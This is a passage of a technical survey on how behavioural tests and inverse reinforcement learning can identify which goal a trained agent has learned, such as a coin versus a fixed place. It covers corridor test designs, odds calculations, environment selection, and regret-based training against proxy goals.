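The closest match is *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), which used LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions and changed tasks. It trained a 9-billion-parameter planning model, first by imitating examples from a stronger planner and then by reinforcement learning. The model's success rate over 800 episodes rose from 18.1% to 65.1% after imitation, then to 71.0% after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 121 episodes it had previously failed, but failed 74 it had previously solved. Success rates alone can't show in how many of those failures the robot returned to an old place.

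No published study appears to have trained a robot by reinforcement learning with the target always in one place, then swapped the target and recorded where the gripper first closed. Such a test would be closer to the CoinRun and maze experiments than any existing robot test. The experimenter would also need to repeat it with a new request in an unchanged scene, because a swap alone would still not show whether the scene or the instruction had sent the arm to the old place.

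## How far a set of tests can identify a goal

A swap, a new start point or a mirrored level can rule out some goals, but usually leaves several others that fit the agent's behaviour. Whether more tests could eventually leave only one is a question for inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer an agent's reward function from what it does. Most of this research is about inferring what a human demonstrator wants, but an experimenter testing a trained agent faces the same problem.

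### Two kinds of ambiguity

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) imagine an observer who can build several environments and watch the same agent act optimally in each. They distinguish ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that a new environment might remove.

Amin and Singh call the permanent kind representational. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to the reward for every state, doesn't change the agent's best behaviour in any environment. (A state is a full description of the situation, such as which square the agent is on.) For example, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states has the same best behaviour as one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard such sets of rewards as the same goal in different units.

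A reward function that gives every state the same reward is also consistent with the results of every experiment, because all behaviour is optimal under it, including walking straight to the coin each time.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long it collects rewards. In the mazes that Brown and Young used, each step gives a reward of -0.1 and the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal object. If they had added 0.2 to every reward, the agent would have received 0.1 for each step it stayed away from the object, and its best policy would have been to avoid it until time ran out.

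Amin and Singh use the term "experimental" for the kind of ambiguity that more tests can remove. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and that path passes through square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y a little. A maze where the routes to x and y separate can show which is true. Further mazes can let the observer compare how much the agent values each square. For example, the observer might find that the agent settles for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

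The ten-cell corridor has this kind of ambiguity. The coin and cell 10 are different goals rather than the same goal in different units, because an agent seeking the coin would act differently from one seeking cell 10 if the coin were elsewhere.

### How many environments it takes

Amin and Singh prove that a small number of environments is enough to identify the agent's goal if the observer can make any action lead to any state. The observer first finds the best state by making the agent choose between two states at a time. One environment can contain many of these choices, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. Then, in every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. The observer can measure how much each state is worth to the agent by adjusting the odds of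 the gamble until the agent's choice changes.

With 100 states, finding the best one takes 7 environments and finding the worst takes another 7. Seven more are enough to measure all the remaining values to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 21.

Experimenters can move a maze's walls, but they can't make a single step carry a mouse to the far corner, so Amin and Singh also tested a method that chooses among ordinary 10-by-10 mazes. It picks the maze that should rule out the most candidate reward functions even if the agent's behaviour is as uninformative as possible. In the test, one random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the method's largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even with the best of many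 settings.

These mazes attach rewards to squares, so the method can only find place goals. To allow for an object goal, the observer has to include the coin's position in the state. The ten-cell corridor then has 100 states, one for each combination of agent position and coin position.

This introduces a further ambiguity, which Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe. They study agents that choose partly at random, with better actions more likely. If such an agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), its behaviour in one environment fits every reward function of the form

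r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′).

Here λ measures how random the agent is, T gives the probability of reaching each next state s′, and the sum runs over all s′. The observer can choose any value v for each state, so with one environment, r has as many free parameters as there are states. A second environment gives another equation for the same r. If actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, the two equations determine r up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether two environments differ enough.

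They also prove that no number of environments can identify the reward function if the state includes something that never changes or that changes independently of the agent. The coin's position is an example if the agent can't move the coin and all episodes are equally long. The agent's reward function could give it extra reward at every step of any level where the coin is on the left. The agent can't affect this extra reward, so its behaviour would never reveal it. The extra reward doesn't matter for predicting where the agent walks, but it could matter if the agent were later able to carry coins.

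### What has to be true of the agent

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, behavioural experiments can in principle identify a goal under four strong assumptions:

- the agent can observe the whole environment
- having a goal means choosing the best possible actions for it
- the agent generalizes perfectly to new environments
- the observer can design environments and test the agent in them

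The researchers think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents. For the game agents, the third assumption, that the agent behaves optimally, is the most problematic, because a method that relies on it would treat a lost mouse's mistakes as evidence of what the mouse values.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an agent's behaviour in environments where it has not been tested. They assume that the agent acts on an internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where the observer has watched it, and that the agent chooses the best action according to the model. Even under these assumptions, the observer often can't predict what the agent will do after the environment changes.

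In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and its patients then start taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit everything observed before the change but would lead the AI to choose opposite treatments after it. They derive the exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one choice, and show that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the possibilities. An observer who knows only that something has changed, and not how, can't rule out any choice.

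These results assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize. Bellot and colleagues then drop that assumption and consider an agent that has learned a proxy. They conclude that the observer can't infer anything about what the agent will choose in a new environment without some assumption about how the proxy relates to the recorded reward. Assuming a correlation helps, but in the medical example the observer still can't rule out either treatment, even if the AI's own measure of health agrees with the recorded one at least 90% of the time when the record shows a healthy patient.

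An experimenter with a maze can avoid part of this problem by running the agent in the new level, but the limit still applies to every level the experimenter hasn't tried. Even if the agent went to the coin in fifty levels, predicting that it will do so in the next one requires an assumption about how it generalizes.

### What ten choices are worth

Trained agents often choose partly at random, so one run rarely shows conclusively which goal an agent has. Suppose an agent starts at a fork, with the coin along one branch and the coin's old place along the other. It takes the branch that leads to its goal with probability 0.9, whether that goal is the coin or the place.

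Each choice of the coin's branch multiplies the odds in favour of the object goal by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and each choice of the other branch divides them by 9. If the agent takes the coin's branch in nine of ten such levels, the evidence favours the object goal by

9⁹ / 9 = 9⁸ = 43,046,721,

or about 43 million to one. An experimenter who had thought the place goal a thousand times more likely beforehand would still end up with odds of about 43,000 to one for the object goal.

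If the coin is in its old place, both hypotheses predict the same branch with probability 0.9. Each choice then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 or 0.1/0.1, both of which equal 1, so the odds are unchanged even after a thousand such levels.

The ten choices favor the object goal over the place goal by a factor of 43 million, but they can't distinguish the object goal from a third hypothesis that makes the same predictions. The agent may seek anything yellow, and the coin is the only yellow thing in the maze. Suppose the experimenter begins with a probability of 50% for the place goal and 25% each for the coin and for yellow things. After the ten choices, the place goal has a probability of about 1 in 43 million, and the other two have about 50% each. More levels of the same kind would not change the balance between those two. A level with a yellow gem would help separate them, because the two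 hypotheses predict different behavior there.

The figure also depends on the assumed probabilities. If each hypothesis predicted its own branch with a probability of only 0.6, the same ten choices would give odds of 1.5⁸, or about 26 to one. The calculation is valid only if the choices are independent. If the coin's branch was better lit in all ten levels, the ten choices might provide little more evidence than a single choice.

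Even odds can also be misleading. If the agent takes each branch five times, the evidence favours neither goal. But an agent choosing at random would be about 165 times as likely to produce that sequence as an agent with either goal, so the experimenter should doubt both hypotheses.

### Seven manipulations and five hypotheses

Multiplying odds is useful only when the hypotheses predict different things, so the experimenter needs to work out the predictions first. Consider a corridor of 15 cells in the middle of a picture 25 columns wide. In training, the agent always starts in cell 1, next to a red wall at the left-hand end. The coin is always in cell 10, which appears in column 15 of the picture, and touching it ends the episode. Five different agents would do equally well:

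- One with an arena-place goal seeks the tenth cell from the red wall.
- One with an image-place goal seeks column 15 of the picture.
- One with a direction goal keeps going towards the right of the picture.
- One with an object goal seeks the coin.
- One with an action habit presses "right" nine times and then stops.

In the tests, touching the coin no longer ends the episode. The table shows the cell, counted from the red wall, where each agent should end up.

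| Manipulation | Arena place | Image place | Direction | Object | Action habit | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moved to cell 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Arena place, image place, habit |
| Reward removed | 10 | 10 | 15 | No prediction | 10 | Arena place, image place, habit |
| Decoy in cell 10, reward in cell 5 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 10 | Arena place, image place, habit |
| Random spawn point (here cell 4) | 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 13 | Arena place, image place, object |
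| Arena shifted three columns right | 10 | 7 | 15 | 10 | 10 | Arena place, object, habit |
| Level mirrored | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 1 | Arena place with object; direction with habit |
| Camera shifted three columns left | 10 | 7 | 15 | 10 | 10 | Arena place, object, habit |

Every row contains a tie, so no single manipulation in the table can identify the goal.

The decoy doesn't separate any more of the five hypotheses than moving the reward does, but it is still worth adding because it shows whether an agent at the old place will take whatever is there. Removing the reward is a weaker test than moving it, for the same reason as in the robot test with the missing salad dressing.

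Nothing surrounds the corridor, so the agent receives the same picture whether the arena or the camera shifts, and the two tests give identical results. The tests would differ if the agent could see a room beyond the maze, or if it were a robot whose arm stayed in place when the camera moved.

The direction goal stands out in most rows only because the coin was not at the edge in training, as the reward was in CoinRun and the corner mazes.

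### A small set of tests

Two manipulations from the table, moving the reward and mirroring the level, are enough to separate all five hypotheses. After these manipulations, respectively, the arena-place agent ends up in cells 10 and 10, the image-place agent in 10 and 6, the direction agent in 15 and 1, the object agent in 5 and 10, and the habit agent in 10 and 1.

The mirrored level is the weak part of this pair. The direction and habit agents should stay in cell 1 there, but an agent that is confused by the unfamiliar scenery or has never learned to walk left might also stay.

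A safer set uses three tests and keeps the corridor in its usual orientation. In the first test, the experimenter moves the coin to cell 5 and puts a decoy in cell 10. In the second, the experimenter moves the start to cell 4 and returns the coin to its usual place. In the third, the experimenter shifts the arena, with the start and coin in their usual cells.

| Hypothesis | Coin moved, with decoy | Start moved | Arena shifted |
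|---|---|---|---|
| Arena place | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Image place | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Direction | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Object | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Action habit | 10 | 13 | 10 |

No two rows are the same, and all three tests are needed. Only the first separates the arena place from the object, only the second separates it from the habit, and only the third separates it from the image place.

Tests should record the agent's final cell, not just whether it got the coin. With only yes-or-no results, two tests have four possible outcomes, too few to distinguish five hypotheses. The exact cell is also stronger evidence. Suppose an agent reaches its predicted cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends up in any of the other 14 with equal probability. One run that ends in a cell only one hypothesis predicts then favours that hypothesis by 126 to one over each of the others. Real errors are less evenly spread,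 since a lost agent probably ends up against a wall more often than in cell 7, so the true figure would be lower.

The derivation assumes that the agent has exactly one of the five goals or habits, has the same one in all three tests, and can still find its way. It also assumes that the agent can see the coin and will stop there, although it never had to stop in training because reaching the coin ended the episode.

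The list of hypotheses is the most doubtful part. An agent that pressed "right" out of habit and never stopped would match the direction goal in all seven rows. Separating the two takes a level where the agent must first go left to get further right, which a straight corridor can't provide. The arena place is also ambiguous. Cell 10 is both the tenth cell from the red wall and the sixth from the opposite wall, and the tests can't distinguish these descriptions because none of the seven manipulations changes the corridor's length. An experimenter who thought of either possibility could easily add a test for it, but passing the three tests would not suggest that one was needed.

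### Choosing the next environment automatically

An experimenter can find levels that separate the hypotheses by hand when there are only five hypotheses and a corridor, but a program has to search for them when there are many possible goals and thousands of mazes.

*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) describes a way to choose environments for learning an unknown reward. For each available environment, the method finds the policy that does best on average across the reward functions that are still plausible. It then picks the environment where this policy is expected to fall furthest short of one designed for the true reward.

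In the training corridor, a single policy is perfect for both the coin and cell 10, so the shortfall is zero. At a fork where the coin and the old place are equally far away and reaching either ends the episode, no policy can achieve both goals. If the two goals are equally plausible, the best policy earns on average half of what a policy that knew the right goal would earn, so the method would choose the fork.

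In one example, a maze has three goal squares and the demonstrator always walks to the nearest one. Repeating the same maze would never reveal the other two goals, but the method located all three after demonstrations in three chosen mazes.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) describe a method that first tries each available environment in turn, then keeps choosing the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the remaining error in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, part of the error may never go away, because more demonstrations can't reveal an aspect of the reward that no available environment reveals.

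They tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes with three goals of different values. A version that skipped the initial round did as well with 20 demonstrations as trying the mazes in turn did with 100. The version with the guarantee needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The demonstrator was a computed optimal policy, and the method was given its degree of randomness, so a trained network with gaps in its skills would be a harder case.

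### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

An experimenter can also use separating levels to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, the difference between the best possible expected score in a level and the agent's own. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A program that searches for high-regret levels should therefore find ones that separate the two goals, without anyone specifying the wrong goal.

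The first of two theorems shows that when levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough in training, ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and does badly on the true goal in a new mix of levels.

The second theorem is about training that minimizes the agent's largest regret in any level. If such training comes within some margin of the lowest achievable value, the agent's average score comes within the same margin of the best possible on every mix of those levels. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act perfectly in each one, so the lowest achievable value is zero. An agent within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, even a rare one where ignoring the cheese would barely lower its average score.

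The guarantee requires a search that can find the worst levels and a reward that is correct in those levels. It weakens in proportion to how far the search falls short, and it covers only levels the search can reach.

In the experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two existing search methods. Robust Prioritized Level Replay samples levels from the original mix, keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small changes to the levels it keeps. Both methods usually trained the agent on distinguishing levels far more often than those levels occurred in the original mix.

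In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to have the cheese outside the corner before it produced cheese-seeking agents. Both methods needed only 1%, and some versions needed less. The best results came from ACCEL when the program calculated the highest possible score exactly. This version worked in all three environments at every share above zero tested, down to one level in 100,000.

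The methods failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the search to find. Level replay can't keep a level it has never sampled, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that could do this, ACCEL could prevent the problem even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used an estimate of regret. Outside simple mazes, a program usually can't calculate the best possible score, so the researchers also tried estimating regret by subtracting the agent's recent average score in a level from its highest score there. If an agent has never done well in a level, both numbers are low and the estimated regret is close to zero, however much better it could have done. The distinguishing levels in Keys and Chests have few chests,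 so agents rarely score well there by chance.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe the same difficulty more generally. The best policy is usually unknown, estimates that rely on the agent's own predictions of reward can be biased, and estimates from sampled scores are noisy. They instead measure how much a trial update on a level changes the network's parameters, and train on the levels that cause the largest changes. In unfamiliar mazes, this method achieved a summary score of 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier method.

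They did not test whether it prevents an agent from learning the wrong goal. It might miss some of the most important levels, because if an agent never touches the cheese in those levels and has come to expect no reward there, it would probably learn little from failing again.

Even an exact measure of regret is better suited to training an agent than to identifying its goal. An agent that runs past the coin to cell 10 may have the same regret as one that runs past it to cell 15, though they have learned different goals. A level with no coin is a good test of which of those cells an agent heads for, but the search would skip it because no policy can score there and its regret is therefore zero.

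Villin and colleagues' method, which selects mazes for information rather than regret, often picked ones where walls blocked every goal. When these mazes had open space to move in, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that it valued all reachable squares equally. A mouse that had learned to seek one of those squares would have gone straight to it.
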